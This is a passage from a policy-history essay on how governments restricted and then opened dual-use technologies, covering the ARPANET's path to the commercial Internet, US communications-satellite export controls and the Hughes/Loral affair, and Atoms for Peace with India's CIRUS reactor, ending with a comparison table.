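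Congress is considering a return to formal control. Payload's *Intel Authorization Act Proposes Limiting Commercial EO Access* reports that in mid-2026 the House intelligence committee approved a bill with measures to stop operators from sharing "sensitive imagery that could harm national security". The committee has also asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole industry, according to NEWSru.co.il's Russian-language report of 2 December, *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026). O'Connell objected that China could easily supply pictures of the same places, an argument he had helped write into the 2020 rule.

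## ARPANET: from a closed defence network to the commercial Internet

Most people could not use the ARPANET, the computer network that the Defense Department started in 1969, because the department paid for it and meant it for its own researchers. Officials had limited GPS signals, encryption and satellite images, by contrast, because they feared what an enemy could do with them. The ARPANET's rules limited who could connect, and later rules limited what traffic a publicly funded network could carry. The rules did not cover the design, which engineers published, so people who could not join were free to build compatible networks. By April 1995 those networks had replaced the restricted ones.

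### Why outsiders could build compatible networks

The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), which funds research for the Defense Department, wanted to link the computers at the laboratories it supported. Its network, ARPANET, used packet switching, in which the sending computer cuts a message into small packets and labels each with its destination. Switches along the way forward each packet by the best route available at that moment, and the receiving computer puts the packets back in order. This lets many users share one line, whereas an ordinary telephone call at the time tied up a whole circuit.

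Nobody could have kept packet switching secret for long. Paul Baran of RAND published the idea in 1964 as a way for communications to survive a nuclear attack, and Donald Davies came up with it independently in Britain. *The building of the Internet* (Hart, Reed and Bar) reports that Larry Roberts, who planned the ARPANET, had read neither of them. By 1975, Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), the company that built the ARPANET's switches, was selling a similar service called Telenet.

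The ARPANET's first protocols, the rules computers follow to exchange data, could not easily connect it to other kinds of network, such as radio and satellite links. In May 1974 Vinton Cerf and Robert Kahn published a design for connecting different networks, which became TCP/IP. The Internet Protocol (IP) gives every packet of data an address that means the same thing on every network. A gateway, a computer attached to two networks, removes the first network's formatting from a packet, reads the address and sends the packet on in the second network's format. Neither network has to change how it works internally. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) runs only on the computers at the two ends, which number the data and resend any that is lost.

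A university could build a network from published papers and ordinary leased telephone lines. It needed the Defense Department's consent only to connect to the people already on the ARPANET. DARPA also helped outsiders copy the technology by paying programmers, from 1980, to add TCP/IP to Berkeley Unix, an operating system that any site with a Unix licence could get free. The ARPANET switched to TCP/IP in January 1983.

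### The defence researchers' network and CSNET

The ARPANET had 4 nodes at the end of 1969 and 111 host computers by March 1977. Only defence agencies and their contractors could use it, but the contractors included universities such as Stanford, Berkeley and MIT. Computer scientists used it most, largely for email and logging in to remote computers.

Computer scientists at other universities felt they were falling behind. Several of them asked the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds academic research, to extend the technology to everyone in their field (Kahin and McConnell, *Toward a Public Metanetwork*, 1992). Their Computer Science Network (CSNET) had 40 working sites in 1983 and 200 sites in 12 countries by 1988. The NSF paid to set it up on condition that it support itself within five years, so members paid for access, by the minute if they dialled in.

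CSNET was not open to the general public, but it showed that the Defense Department was willing to let some outsiders communicate with ARPANET users. DARPA signed an agreement to exchange traffic with CSNET, so hundreds of researchers without defence contracts could write to ARPANET users through a network the department did not control.

### The military split of 1983

In October 1983 the Defense Department divided the ARPANET, which had grown to more than 100 nodes. It moved 60 of them to a new network, MILNET, for strictly military work. More than 40 stayed on the ARPANET for research, and gateways connected the two networks.

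Kahin and McConnell attribute MILNET's split from the ARPANET to congestion. Hart and colleagues describe it as part of a larger expansion, for which the Pentagon got permission to enlarge MILNET to 3,600 nodes. Security was another reason. The Defense Communications Agency, which ran the network, had begun to worry about intruders now that home computers and modems were cheap. For years, anyone who knew the telephone number of one of the ARPANET's dial-in ports could connect without a password. In the summer of 1983 the FBI caught a group of young people from Milwaukee who had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. They had used Telenet, but the same method would have worked on the ARPANET. The split let the agency tighten access to MILNET while researchers kept a less restricted network for experiments.

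The gateways made the separation incomplete. In 1986 Clifford Stoll, who managed computers at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, noticed a 75-cent accounting error and traced it to an intruder in West Germany. The man was using the laboratory's machines to reach American military computers, and his group was selling what it found to the KGB. Stoll watched him try to break into about 450 computers and get into more than 30.

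### The Morris worm of 1988

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. It got in by exploiting a debugging feature that many sites had left on in their mail software, and a flaw in a program that reported who was logged in. It also guessed weak passwords and used each computer's list of trusted machines.

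The worm deleted nothing, but it ran so many copies of itself that machines soon became unusable. A new copy normally stopped if it found that the machine already had one. Morris expected administrators to block the worm by faking the presence of a copy, so he made one copy in seven carry on regardless.

The usual estimate that the worm infected 6,000 computers is little better than a guess. It assumes that about 60,000 computers were connected to the Internet and that one in ten was infected. The worm could run on only two makes of computer, both using versions of Berkeley Unix. The free software that had spread TCP/IP so quickly had also given a large share of the network the same flaws.

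The Defense Communications Agency cut MILNET's gateways to the ARPANET for about a day, which it could not have done before the two networks were split in 1983. Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and other universities analysed the worm and sent out fixes, but sites that had disconnected themselves could not receive them. DARPA then set up a centre at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate the response to later incidents. A court convicted Morris under a 1986 computer-crime law and sentenced him to probation, community service and a fine.

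Nobody in authority responded to the worm by narrowing access to the research networks. Doing so would have made little sense, because Morris was a computer science student at a leading university, the sort of person the networks were for.

### NSFNET and its acceptable use policy

In the mid-1980s the NSF opened five supercomputing centres and needed a network so that scientists elsewhere could use them. Kahn, by then at DARPA, hoped the ARPANET could do the job. Hart and colleagues report that the Defense Department's purchasing procedures and the telephone companies' slow delivery of lines delayed new nodes so badly that the NSF decided to build its own network, NSFNET. Dennis Jennings, who first led the programme, made it a general research network rather than one serving only the supercomputers, according to Living Internet's *NSFNET*. He also chose TCP/IP, so NSFNET could connect to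 everything already using it.

NSFNET linked campus networks to regional networks, and regional networks to a national backbone that the NSF let them use for free. In 1987 the NSF chose Merit, a consortium of Michigan universities, to run a faster backbone with IBM and the telephone company MCI. Traffic on the backbone grew from 200 million packets a month in August 1988 to 11 billion a month in early 1992.

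Use of the ARPANET fell as researchers moved to NSFNET. The network was costing DARPA about $11 million a year when the agency closed it in June 1990, without ever having opened it to the public.

NSFNET was also restricted. By law, the NSF could support computing "primarily for research and education in the sciences and engineering", so it adopted an acceptable use policy that limited what traffic the publicly funded backbone could carry. From 1988 the traffic had to support "scientific research and other scholarly activities". In 1990 the NSF changed the permitted purpose to academic research and education, and in February 1992 it added companies' research arms, provided they were engaged in open scholarly work.

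The policy allowed or barred traffic based on its purpose, not on who sent it. A company's chemist could send data to a university partner, but the university could not advertise. A supplier could announce a new product for laboratories but could not promote it. A parent could write to a student about coursework, and probably about other things if the messages were infrequent. The NSF did not inspect traffic and looked into misuse only when somebody complained, so the policy depended heavily on users' honesty.

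Companies that sold network connections faced a firmer limit. They could use the backbone to reach universities for research, but not to carry traffic between their own paying customers. BTW Media's *the acceptable use policy as an invisible allocation rule* describes the policy as a way of allocating a subsidised service. That seems right, because if the NSF had carried all commercial traffic free, taxpayers would have paid for businesses' communications while private carriers tried to sell the same service.

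### Commercialization and privatization

*Commercialization of the Internet* (Kahin, 1990; RFC 1192) reports on a Harvard workshop that tried to work out how the NSF could withdraw. At the workshop, Stephen Wolff, who ran the NSF's networking division, distinguished two changes that people often confused: commercialization, which meant letting commercial users and providers onto the network, and privatization, which meant ending the federal role in providing or subsidising it.

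Private use of a network and private provision of it can occur separately. Many companies had used the ARPANET while the government paid for all of it. By 1990, private companies owned NSFNET's lines and mostly private organisations ran it, but its rules still prohibited ordinary business traffic. The NSF contributed less than $3 million of the backbone's annual cost of about $10 million. The state of Michigan paid $1 million, and IBM and MCI contributed the rest in services.

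| Network | Who or what it admitted | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| ARPANET, 1969–1990 | Defence agencies and their contractors | Defense Department |
| CSNET, 1981–1991 | Computer scientists, including some in companies | NSF until 1986, then members |
| NSFNET backbone, 1986–1995 | Traffic that supported research and education | NSF, Michigan, IBM and MCI |
| Commercial carriers, from about 1990 | Almost any traffic | Customers |

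Kahin argues that the free backbone encouraged wasteful use and discouraged investment, since private carriers had to compete with a free service. The NSF could instead have charged for the backbone and given its users the money to spend with any carrier. But grants to individual researchers would have widened the gap between scientists with federal funding and everyone else, and grants to the regional networks would have favoured some over others where they competed. Rural networks also needed much more line per member, while the new private carriers were concentrating on cities with many research laboratories.

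Wolff suggested privatizing one function at a time, starting by barring electronic mail and news from the backbone so that private companies would carry them. Kahin estimated that this would cut traffic by about 30%. With traffic growing by a fraction *g* each month, the backbone would be as full as before after *t* months, where

0.7 × (1 + *g*)ᵗ = 1.

At Kahin's figure of 15 to 20% growth a month, *t* is between 2.0 and 2.6 months. Packet counts in Hart and colleagues suggest growth nearer 10%, which would make *t* 3.7 months. Either way, the relief would have been brief, and the weaker regional networks would have lost members who had joined mainly for email.

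Kahin also thought that weak regional networks might need commercial services to attract enough members to survive without a subsidy. If so, commercialization would have to come before the subsidy ended, which it did by several years.

### Commercial mail and the first Internet companies

After leaving the government, Cerf helped develop MCI Mail, a commercial email service. In 1988 he proposed linking it to NSFNET, and in the summer of 1989 federal officials allowed the connection as an experiment. Wolff justified it by arguing that researchers could now reach more of the people they needed to contact. *Internet Ascendant, Part 2*, a narrative history of these years, calls that reasoning a stretch. CompuServe and other mail companies soon had links too. As a side effect, customers of rival mail companies could write to one another for the first time, through a network that was officially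 for research.

Three companies also began selling full Internet connections: UUNET, Performance Systems International (PSI) and General Atomics, which ran a Californian network called CERFnet. PSI's founders, William Schrader and Martin Schoffstall, came from New York's NSF-supported regional network, whose board had not wanted to sell connections to businesses. UUNET and PSI sent research traffic over the NSF's free backbone and everything else over their own long-distance lines.

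In 1991 the three joined their networks at the Commercial Internet Exchange (CIX). Each paid the same fee for the exchange and carried the others' traffic without charge, whatever its purpose. Businesses could now send each other messages without using the government's backbone, which avoided its acceptable use policy. This was legal because the policy applied only to that backbone.

By early 1992, members of the public could buy access to the Internet. Kahin and McConnell found that a Boston service called the World charged $20 a month for 20 hours, while Netcom, in California, charged $17.50 a month for unlimited dial-up access. Subscribers could send mail anywhere on the Internet but could not use interactive services, such as logging in to a distant computer, across the NSF's backbone.

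### The dispute over the backbone's contractor

The backbone's operators wanted commercial customers as well. In September 1990, during an expensive upgrade to 45 megabits a second, Merit, IBM and MCI set up a non-profit company, Advanced Network and Services (ANS), to build and run the faster network. Merit bought service from ANS on the NSF's behalf. In 1991 ANS created a for-profit subsidiary, ANS CO+RE, which sold capacity on the same lines to businesses. Wolff agreed partly because he feared ANS would otherwise build a separate commercial Internet.

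Schrader, whose company now had to compete with ANS, told a reporter, "It's like taking a Federal park and giving it to K Mart." He had an obvious interest, and PSI had itself grown out of a subsidised network. But his complaint had substance, because ANS had the research backbone as a guaranteed customer and sat at the centre of the network that every university used. Wolff (1991), in *ANS Competitor to Announce?*, pointed out that Merit had won its award in an open competition. That was true, but the bidders in 1987 were competing to run a research network. Wolff granted the right to sell commercial service over it later, in a letter.

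ANS's defenders could answer that its owners had paid for much of what they were now using. Merit's team had bid $14 million for five years' work, while its rivals had bid $25 million and $40 million, and IBM and MCI had covered the rest of the real cost. They presumably expected to earn it back by learning a new business, but a losing bidder might also have bid less if it had known about the commercial rights.

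The dispute briefly threatened to split the Internet. ANS at first refused to connect the research part of its network with the for-profit carriers, then offered to connect them for a fee based on traffic. The CIX members refused to pay, and for some months businesses on one side could not reliably reach businesses on the other. In 1992 ANS and the CIX members agreed to a trial connection.

In March 1992 the House Subcommittee on Science held a hearing on the NSF's management of the network, and its chairman, Rick Boucher, asked the agency's inspector general to investigate. In a review released in the spring of 1993, the inspector general found no serious problems in how the NSF had run the backbone and was "favorably impressed" with the programme overall, but made 17 recommendations. According to *Internet Ascendant, Part 2*, the inspector general considered the NSF's decisions hasty but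 did not find them corrupt.

Gordon Cook, who published a critical newsletter on the subject, is less forgiving in *Conditions of NSFnet privatization apparently not Enforced* (1994). He notes that the NSF had skipped several internal reviews before Wolff's letter, which made the inspector general less confident in concluding that Wolff had acted properly. The letter had required ANS's commercial customers to pay at least the full average cost of their traffic, with the money going to improve the network. Cook asked the NSF under the Freedom of Information Act how it was checking this. The NSF replied that it had no data on how ANS set its charges and no documents from ANS showing that ANS had complied.

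The conditions were the main protection against an unfair advantage, but more than three years after setting them, the NSF could not say whether ANS was meeting them. Missing paperwork does not prove that ANS broke the terms, and the NSF said it was getting a document from Merit on how the money had been spent. The charge of unfairness was never really settled, though it mattered less once the NSF had decided to replace the arrangement.

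### The 1992 law and the end of the backbone

At the March hearing, Wolff defended the acceptable use policy as the most liberal one the NSF's lawyers could find under existing law (*Testimony of Dr. Stephen S. Wolff*, 1992). Boucher then sponsored a change to the law, which took effect on 23 October 1992. The change let the NSF support networks that carried substantial traffic unrelated to research and education, if the extra uses would "tend to increase the overall capabilities of the networks" for those purposes. Business customers who helped to pay for bigger lines met that test.

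The law allowed the NSF to accept commercial traffic but did not require it to, and the agency kept its policy while it planned to leave. Wolff had wanted to give the regional networks money to buy long-distance service on the open market as soon as Merit's agreement ended, but the networks told him they were not ready to manage this. Other federal agencies, which relied on NSFNET to reach their own researchers, feared that traffic would get lost between competing carriers.

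In May 1993 the NSF invited bids on a plan to fund four exchange points, near Washington, New York, Chicago and San Francisco, where any carrier could hand traffic to any other. Four companies ran them, so that no single one could control the centre of the network as ANS had by running the backbone. The regional networks received a subsidy that shrank to nothing over four years. On 30 April 1995 the NSF retired the backbone and, with it, the acceptable use policy. Researchers got a new, faster network, which the public could not use.

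In Wolff's terms, privatization was complete in April 1995. Commercialization had largely happened by then, since companies had been exchanging traffic freely at the CIX since 1991. The Internet linked 2,000 computers in 1985 and over 2 million eight years later, according to the National Science Foundation's *NSF Shapes the Internet's Evolution*. During that time, the government's backbone was still formally closed to ordinary business.

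### Whether this was a restricted dual-use technology

The ARPANET had both military and civilian uses, and military units and university researchers shared it for 14 years. It is harder to show that anyone restricted it because it was dangerous. One test is whether the government objected when the people it had shut out got the same thing elsewhere. The government objected strongly when foreign buyers looked for strong encryption, but it did not object to CSNET, with which DARPA agreed to exchange traffic. DARPA also paid for the free software that let others build compatible networks.

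Officials were equally unconcerned about foreign access. In March 1992, 1,697 of the 4,976 networks that could reach each other through NSFNET were outside the United States. Secrecy would have achieved little, because Britain had its own packet-switching pioneers, France had built a national data network called Transpac, and telephone companies were selling packet services based on a different standard. If DARPA had classified TCP/IP in 1974, the world would probably still have connected its computers, somewhat later and with another protocol.

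After 1985 the restriction mainly protected public money. The questions raised at the Harvard workshop and in Wolff's testimony were who should pay, whether competition was fair and what Congress had authorised. The "Security Considerations" section of Kahin's report reads in full, "Security issues are not discussed in this memo." This was a stock phrase in the series, but it fits this debate. Nobody had to persuade the Pentagon that a commercial Internet was safe, as officials had to with GPS, and no intelligence agency bargained over the terms, as the NSA did with encryption.

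This makes the ARPANET the weakest of the four parallels to a security restriction. It most resembles the other three in the 1983 split, when the Defense Department moved its own operations to MILNET, a network it could guard, and lost its main security reason to care who used the rest. MILNET did not open to the public. Its successors still carry the department's unclassified traffic, and separate networks carry its classified traffic.

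## Technologies that were opened and then restricted again

The public still has accurate GPS, strong encryption and the commercial Internet, but the United States tightened access to two other technologies after opening them. It eased its export rules for commercial communications satellites in the 1990s and tightened them in 1999. It also shared civil nuclear technology widely from 1953, after years of secrecy, then joined other suppliers in restricting the most dangerous parts after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974. Neither technology reached the general public as GPS did, since the buyers were companies and governments.

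### How communications satellites moved to the Commerce list

Until 1992 the State Department licensed all communications satellites as munitions, which no other country did. Some had features an army would want, such as resistance to jamming. Officials also worried about launches, because a satellite's makers have to exchange technical details with the people launching it, and a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit has much in common with a long-range missile. Kan (2003), in *China*, a history of the affair written for Congress, reports that the CIA compared the two in 11 categories of technology and found that six were the same, four were similar and only the warhead was unique to missiles.

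American companies were short of rockets after the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986. Two years later President Reagan agreed to let China launch American-built satellites, on terms that barred the companies from passing on anything that could improve Chinese rockets.

In November 1990 President George H. W. Bush ordered officials to take dual-use items off the Munitions List unless this would endanger national security. In 1992 the State Department gave up control of communications satellites, except those with at least one of nine militarily sensitive features. According to *Export Controls* (Schinasi 1998), testimony from the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, the Commerce Department and the manufacturers argued that a satellite built for civilian customers was not a weapon. The State and Defense Departments replied that control should depend on the satellite's sensitivity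 rather than the buyer's intended use. In October 1995 the secretary of state refused to give up control of the remaining satellites. Commerce appealed, and in March 1996 President Clinton gave it control of all of them, on condition that five agencies vote on each licence.

The choice of department had practical effects. When the United States punished China in 1993 for missile-related sales to Pakistan, officials held back the satellites that State controlled and let Commerce's go ahead. But by September 1998 neither department had ever refused a satellite launch licence, so security depended on the conditions attached to the licences. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) examined 43 launch campaigns in China, Russia and Ukraine. For eight of them, Commerce had left out three of the usual five conditions, including the presence of Defense Department monitors. State and Defense had helped review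 those licences and had not objected.

### What American engineers told China

On 26 January 1995, a Chinese Long March rocket exploded and destroyed a satellite built by Hughes. On 15 February 1996, another Long March destroyed a satellite built by Loral. Insurers did not want to rely only on Chinese explanations, so the American companies took part in the inquiries into both failures.

Hughes worked closely with Chinese engineers for about six months. A later Pentagon review found that the company had revealed serious flaws in how the engineers calculated air pressure on the fairing, the shell that protects a satellite during launch. Hughes had also shown them how to predict more accurately the stresses that a rocket and its satellite put on each other in flight. One licensing officer at Commerce cleared the company's report for release without consulting State or Defense.

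Loral chaired a committee of satellite companies that reviewed China's inquiry into the second explosion. The Chinese blamed a defective solder joint in the guidance system, and the committee agreed. The committee interviewed more than 100 Chinese engineers and technicians without an American monitor, produced more than 200 pages of data and analysis, and gave China its report before consulting the State Department. Loral nevertheless said that no sensitive information had been transferred.

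Officials disagreed about how much this helped China's missiles. A Pentagon office concluded in 1997 that the two companies had significantly improved missile guidance and harmed national security. A year later, Admiral Joseph Prueher, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, said Chinese missiles had improved "only incrementally, not by any quantum leaps and bounds". A House Select Committee chaired by Christopher Cox found that Hughes's lessons applied directly to the fairings of rockets that carry Chinese military satellites. Missiles have no bulky satellite to cover, so this is a narrower claim than saying Hughes helped improve them. Loral's work on guidance was closer to missile technology.

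After October 1996, China reported 27 successful launches in a row through 2002. A rocket with a 10% failure rate would have a 6% chance of such a run (0.9²⁷ ≈ 0.06), so the run probably wasn't luck. But nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from American advice, and according to Loral, Chinese engineers had found the bad solder joint themselves.

### The return to the Munitions List in 1999

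The New York Times reported in April 1998 that the Justice Department was investigating both companies. Six months later Clinton signed a defence law that returned communications satellites to the Munitions List from 15 March 1999. The House had first wanted to ban all satellite exports to China, according to the Arms Control Association's *Congress Returns Export Control Over Satellites to State Department*. The final law allowed exports if the president certified that each sale would neither hurt the American launch industry nor measurably improve China's missiles or rockets. Clinton said that moving control to the State Department was unnecessary.

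The partial transfer to Commerce in 1992 deserves more of the blame than the 1996 transfer that critics cited. Both inquiries had ended before the 1996 transfer took effect that autumn. Under the 1992 arrangement, Commerce had licensed the satellite lost in 1995, and its officer cleared the Hughes report. GAO found possible violations or monitoring problems in 14 launch campaigns and traced many of them to confusion over each department's responsibilities. Giving either department sole control would have removed much of that confusion.

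The government stopped future exports and settled charges against the companies, but it could not remove what Chinese engineers had already learned. Loral had agreed in 1997 to sell China the Chinasat-8 satellite for $200 million. In early 2006 the United States was still blocking its launch in China, according to The Space Review's *A short history of export control policy*. Loral settled the charges for $20 million in 2002. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million in 2003.

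### The dispute over lost sales

American satellite makers lost business after 1999, but people disagree about how much of the loss the controls caused. The Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* described an early industry study. The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* made its own estimate a few years later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) repeated figures from a 2007 government study. Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, argues that such studies stopped counting too soon. (The ITAR are the regulations that govern items on the Munitions List.)

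| Source | US share before the change | US share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Industry study in the Los Angeles Times | About 75% | 45% in 2000 |
| The Space Review | 83% on average | 50% |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | 63% in 1996–1998 | 41% in 2002–2005 |
| Hoffner | | 69% in 2013 |

The studies do not all measure the same thing, so the rows are not directly comparable. But by 2013, with the controls still in place, the American share was higher than in the late 1990s. If the controls had caused most of the fall, the share should have stayed low. Hoffner also points out that the statistics record revenue in the year of launch, often three years or more after the order, so the sales of 1996 to 1998 came largely from satellites ordered while State still controlled them. The dot-com crash then bankrupted some of the industry's American customers, including Iridium and Globalstar.

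These objections weaken the case against the controls but don't refute it. Hoffner concedes that the American share in 2013 might have been higher under looser rules. The crash also cannot easily explain the first losses. Between 1998 and 2000, annual orders for Californian communications satellites fell from 16 to 13, while orders for European ones rose from 6 to 16. Combined orders rose from 22 to 29, so the Californians lost share in a growing market. The numbers are small, and the State Department blamed stronger competition and technical faults in American satellites. But Intelsat, one of the largest customers, said it was ready to pay slightly more for a foreign satellite because it struggled to get basic information from American bidders.

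The effect was clearest in China. The Space Review reported in 2006 that no Chinese operator had bought a satellite subject to American export rules since 1999, and that European and Israeli firms had won more than six Chinese orders. It estimated the total American loss at $2.5 billion to $6.0 billion, about half of it from China.

The 2007 government study relied on companies' own reports of their losses from the controls. These came to $588 million a year from 2003 to 2006, about 1% of American space revenue but 17% of foreign sales. The companies wanted looser rules, so they had a reason to blame the controls for lost contracts.

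Foreign firms also tried to design American parts out of their products. In 2002 the French company Alcatel began advertising "ITAR-free" satellites, which customers could launch on Chinese rockets without American permission. The first one flew in April 2005, too late to explain much of the fall in the American share. State Department investigators later found that the best-selling model had contained American parts all along, and that suppliers had failed to get licences for them.

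Because of the controls, American makers probably lost nearly all their Chinese orders and some orders elsewhere, but the industry's lead in the world market does not seem to have suffered lasting damage.

### The partial relaxation of 2014

By 2012 the departments that had resisted the first transfer wanted to loosen the rules. The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) found that treating commercial satellites as munitions did not protect national security, because foreign companies sold equivalent ones. But officials could not act on this because the 1998 law had taken away the president's power to move satellites off the munitions list. Satellites were the only dual-use items that Congress required officials to treat as arms.

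The two departments wanted to ease the rules for satellites, which buyers could get elsewhere, but keep tight control over help with foreign launches, including the kind of advice that had caused the trouble in 1995 and 1996.

In January 2013, Congress gave the president back the power to move satellites off the Munitions List, and most of the new rules took effect on 10 November 2014. Commerce again licensed exports of ordinary communications satellites, along with the less capable imaging satellites, while 16 technologies critical to military functions stayed on the list.

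The United States kept its ban on sales to China. One commenter asked officials to let foreign companies send satellites with up to 25% controlled American content to China without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2014) rejected the request and set the limit at zero. Hoffner thinks excluding China made the relaxation politically possible. Congress had tightened the rules within a year of the first newspaper reports, but loosening them again took more than 15 years.

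### Atoms for Peace and India's reactor

The United States kept its nuclear research secret during the Second World War and continued to do so under the 1946 Atomic Energy Act. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, although some officials had expected the American monopoly to last indefinitely. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing civilian nuclear technology. Under the resulting Atoms for Peace programme, the United States supplied other countries with reactors, nuclear materials and training in return for promises to use them peacefully. Eisenhower's proposal also led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, which inspects civil nuclear sites.

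India was an early beneficiary. In 1955 Canada agreed to give it a research reactor, and the United States agreed to provide heavy water, which contains a heavier kind of hydrogen. The reactor, called CIRUS, started up in July 1960, according to the Nuclear Museum. A reactor of this type can produce material for a bomb in three steps.

1. Heavy water slows the neutrons that uranium atoms release when they split. This keeps the reaction going in natural uranium, so the operator does not need enriched fuel.
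2. Some of the uranium absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium.
3. A reprocessing plant dissolves the used fuel and separates out the plutonium.

As a rule of thumb, such a reactor makes about 0.9 grams of plutonium for every megawatt of heat it produces for a day. CIRUS could produce 40 megawatts. At 70% of full output for a year, it would make

40 × 365 × 0.7 × 0.9 g ≈ 9,200 g, or 9.2 kilograms.

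The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms.

India had promised Canada that it would use the CIRUS reactor and everything the reactor produced "for peaceful purposes only", as Abraham and Ramana recount, and it made a similar promise to the United States about the heavy water the Americans supplied. But both agreements predated the IAEA, and the agency's inspectors did not check CIRUS.

American and Canadian officials had seen the danger. In *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, an American diplomatic cable, Schneider (1974) notes that in 1970 the United States reminded India of its promise. He also quotes a 1972 opinion from Canada's nuclear regulator that someone could easily divert enough material for a first device and write it off as scrap or processing losses.

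On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from the CIRUS reactor. It called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion", which let it claim it had kept its promises. Abraham and Ramana point out that there is no inherent technical difference between a peaceful nuclear explosion and a military one.

India may not have wanted a bomb when it accepted the reactor. *Nuclear Weapons India Nuclear Forces* cites Joseph Cirincione of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, who saw little evidence of Indian interest in nuclear weapons in the 1950s. If he is right, screening buyers more carefully would not have prevented the test, and the suppliers instead needed a way to keep checking on India after its aims changed.

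### The suppliers' new rules

After the test, the United States and six other leading suppliers met secretly in London to agree on common export rules, as Anstey describes. Their group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members went on selling reactors and fuel but restricted reprocessing and enrichment, two technologies that can produce material for a bomb. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the kind that splits most readily. A plant that enriches uranium to the 3 to 5% needed in most power stations can also enrich it to the 90% used in weapons, given more time or a different arrangement of machines. Suppliers still rarely sell either technology.

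The United States also passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. Leventhal (2005) said in *CIRUS Reactor's Role in a U.S.-India Nuclear Agreement* that the law would not have existed without CIRUS. The law required buyers to accept full-scope safeguards, under which inspectors check all of a country's nuclear material, not just what it has imported. Without them, a country could show inspectors its imported reactor and make plutonium in one it had built itself. The Nuclear Suppliers Group later adopted the same condition.

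### Two judgements of Atoms for Peace

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, accepts both common judgements of the programme. He thinks it probably sped up the spread of nuclear weapons, but he also quotes a 2003 article by Peter Lavoy that credits it with "many of the most important elements of today's nuclear nonproliferation regime".

India is strong evidence for the first judgement, although nobody knows how much longer it would have taken to build a bomb without help. Secrecy would not have stopped every country, since the Soviet Union and Britain both had the bomb before Atoms for Peace began supplying anyone.

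The case for the second judgement is that governments accepted inspections partly because they got useful technology in return. In the 1960s President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade or so. Only ten have built or acquired them, and South Africa later gave its weapons up. Inspections are part of the reason, but so are alliances, the cost of a weapons programme and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promised not to build nuclear weapons.

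The two judgements are compatible, because Atoms for Peace helped a few governments that came to want a bomb and also gave inspectors access to many more that did not. Its worst mistake was supplying reactors before there was any system for inspecting them.

### Recalling services, equipment and knowledge

A service is the easiest technology to restrict again, because the supplier has to keep providing it. While the older GPS satellites were in use, American controllers could have restored the deliberate error almost at once. In 2026 the US government was able to restrict one developer's AI models for 19 days because they ran on the developer's own computers.

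Equipment is harder to recall. After India's 1974 nuclear test, Canada and the United States ended their nuclear trade with the country, cutting off its supply of fuel, heavy water and parts from them. But they could not remove the CIRUS reactor, which India kept running until 2010.

Knowledge cannot be recalled. Indian engineers had learned to design and build their own reactors, but the reactors still needed heavy water, which is difficult to make. The Wisconsin Project, a group that tracks the spread of weapons technology, alleged that India had either secretly imported heavy water from China or diverted it from inspected supplies. India denied both charges, and China denied supplying it. If the allegation was true, India's shortage of heavy water gave suppliers some influence long after the knowledge had spread, but only until another seller appeared. Vermeer likewise finds that effective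 controls concentrate on physical goods, and that attempts to control information are often necessary but rarely enough.

India tested nuclear weapons again in 1998 and has never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Even so, the Nuclear Suppliers Group gave it a waiver in 2008 allowing it to join civil nuclear trade. NTI's *India Nuclear Overview* describes India's arsenal as still growing.

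## What the openings had in common and where they differed

If a condition explains why governments open restricted technologies, it should be present in every lasting opening and missing or weaker where a government later closed the technology again. The explanation is more convincing if the decision-makers named that condition as their reason. Of eight plausible conditions, only a replacement safeguard comes close to meeting all three standards, and encryption is a doubtful example of it.

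### Six cases compared

| Case | Foreign availability | Workarounds | Replacement safeguard | Paying users and organised supporters | Official estimate of harm | Legal deadline or duty to review | Could the step be undone? | What the state kept | Years from restriction to opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS accuracy | Partly: Russia's GLONASS | Differential correction | Regional jamming, tested by 2000 | Receiver makers, civil agencies | "Minimal" | Yearly review from 2000, target of 2006 | Yes, while older satellites last | Encrypted military signals | 10 |
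| Encryption | Yes, but few mass-market products | Printed source code, foreign rewrites | Partly: product reviews and sales reports | Software firms, banks, privacy groups | More criminals would use it | Policy review due in 1999 | The rule yes, copies already abroad no | Licences for many sales to foreign governments | About 50, or 8 from the 40-bit limit |
| Satellite imagery | Yes | Buying abroad | Shutter control | Satellite companies | Exposure of bases and troops | From 2020, some limits lapse by default | Future images yes, sold images no | Sharper spy satellites | About 10 for the first limit; still partial |
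| ARPANET | Yes | Compatible networks | Separate military network | Universities, Internet companies | None at issue | None | Hardly | Military and classified networks | About 21, or 26 to the end of the NSF backbone |
| Communications satellites (reversed 1999) | Yes | Satellites advertised as free of American parts | Licence conditions, sometimes missing | Satellite makers and operators | Departments disagreed | 1990 order to move dual-use items | Future sales yes, advice no | Sensitive models until 1996 | Start unclear; 15 to reopen in part |
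| Civil nuclear technology (tightened after 1974) | Yes | Building reactors at home | Promises first, inspections later | Reactor suppliers, buyer governments | Officials knew of the diversion risk by 1972 | None | Fuel yes, reactors and knowledge no | Weapons secrets | About 7 |

How long each technology stayed restricted had no clear relation to how dangerous it was. Nuclear technology, the most dangerous of the six, had the shortest wait, opening seven years after the 1946 secrecy law. Encryption took about half a century, counting from the first post-war controls, mainly because few civilians wanted it until they had computers to connect.

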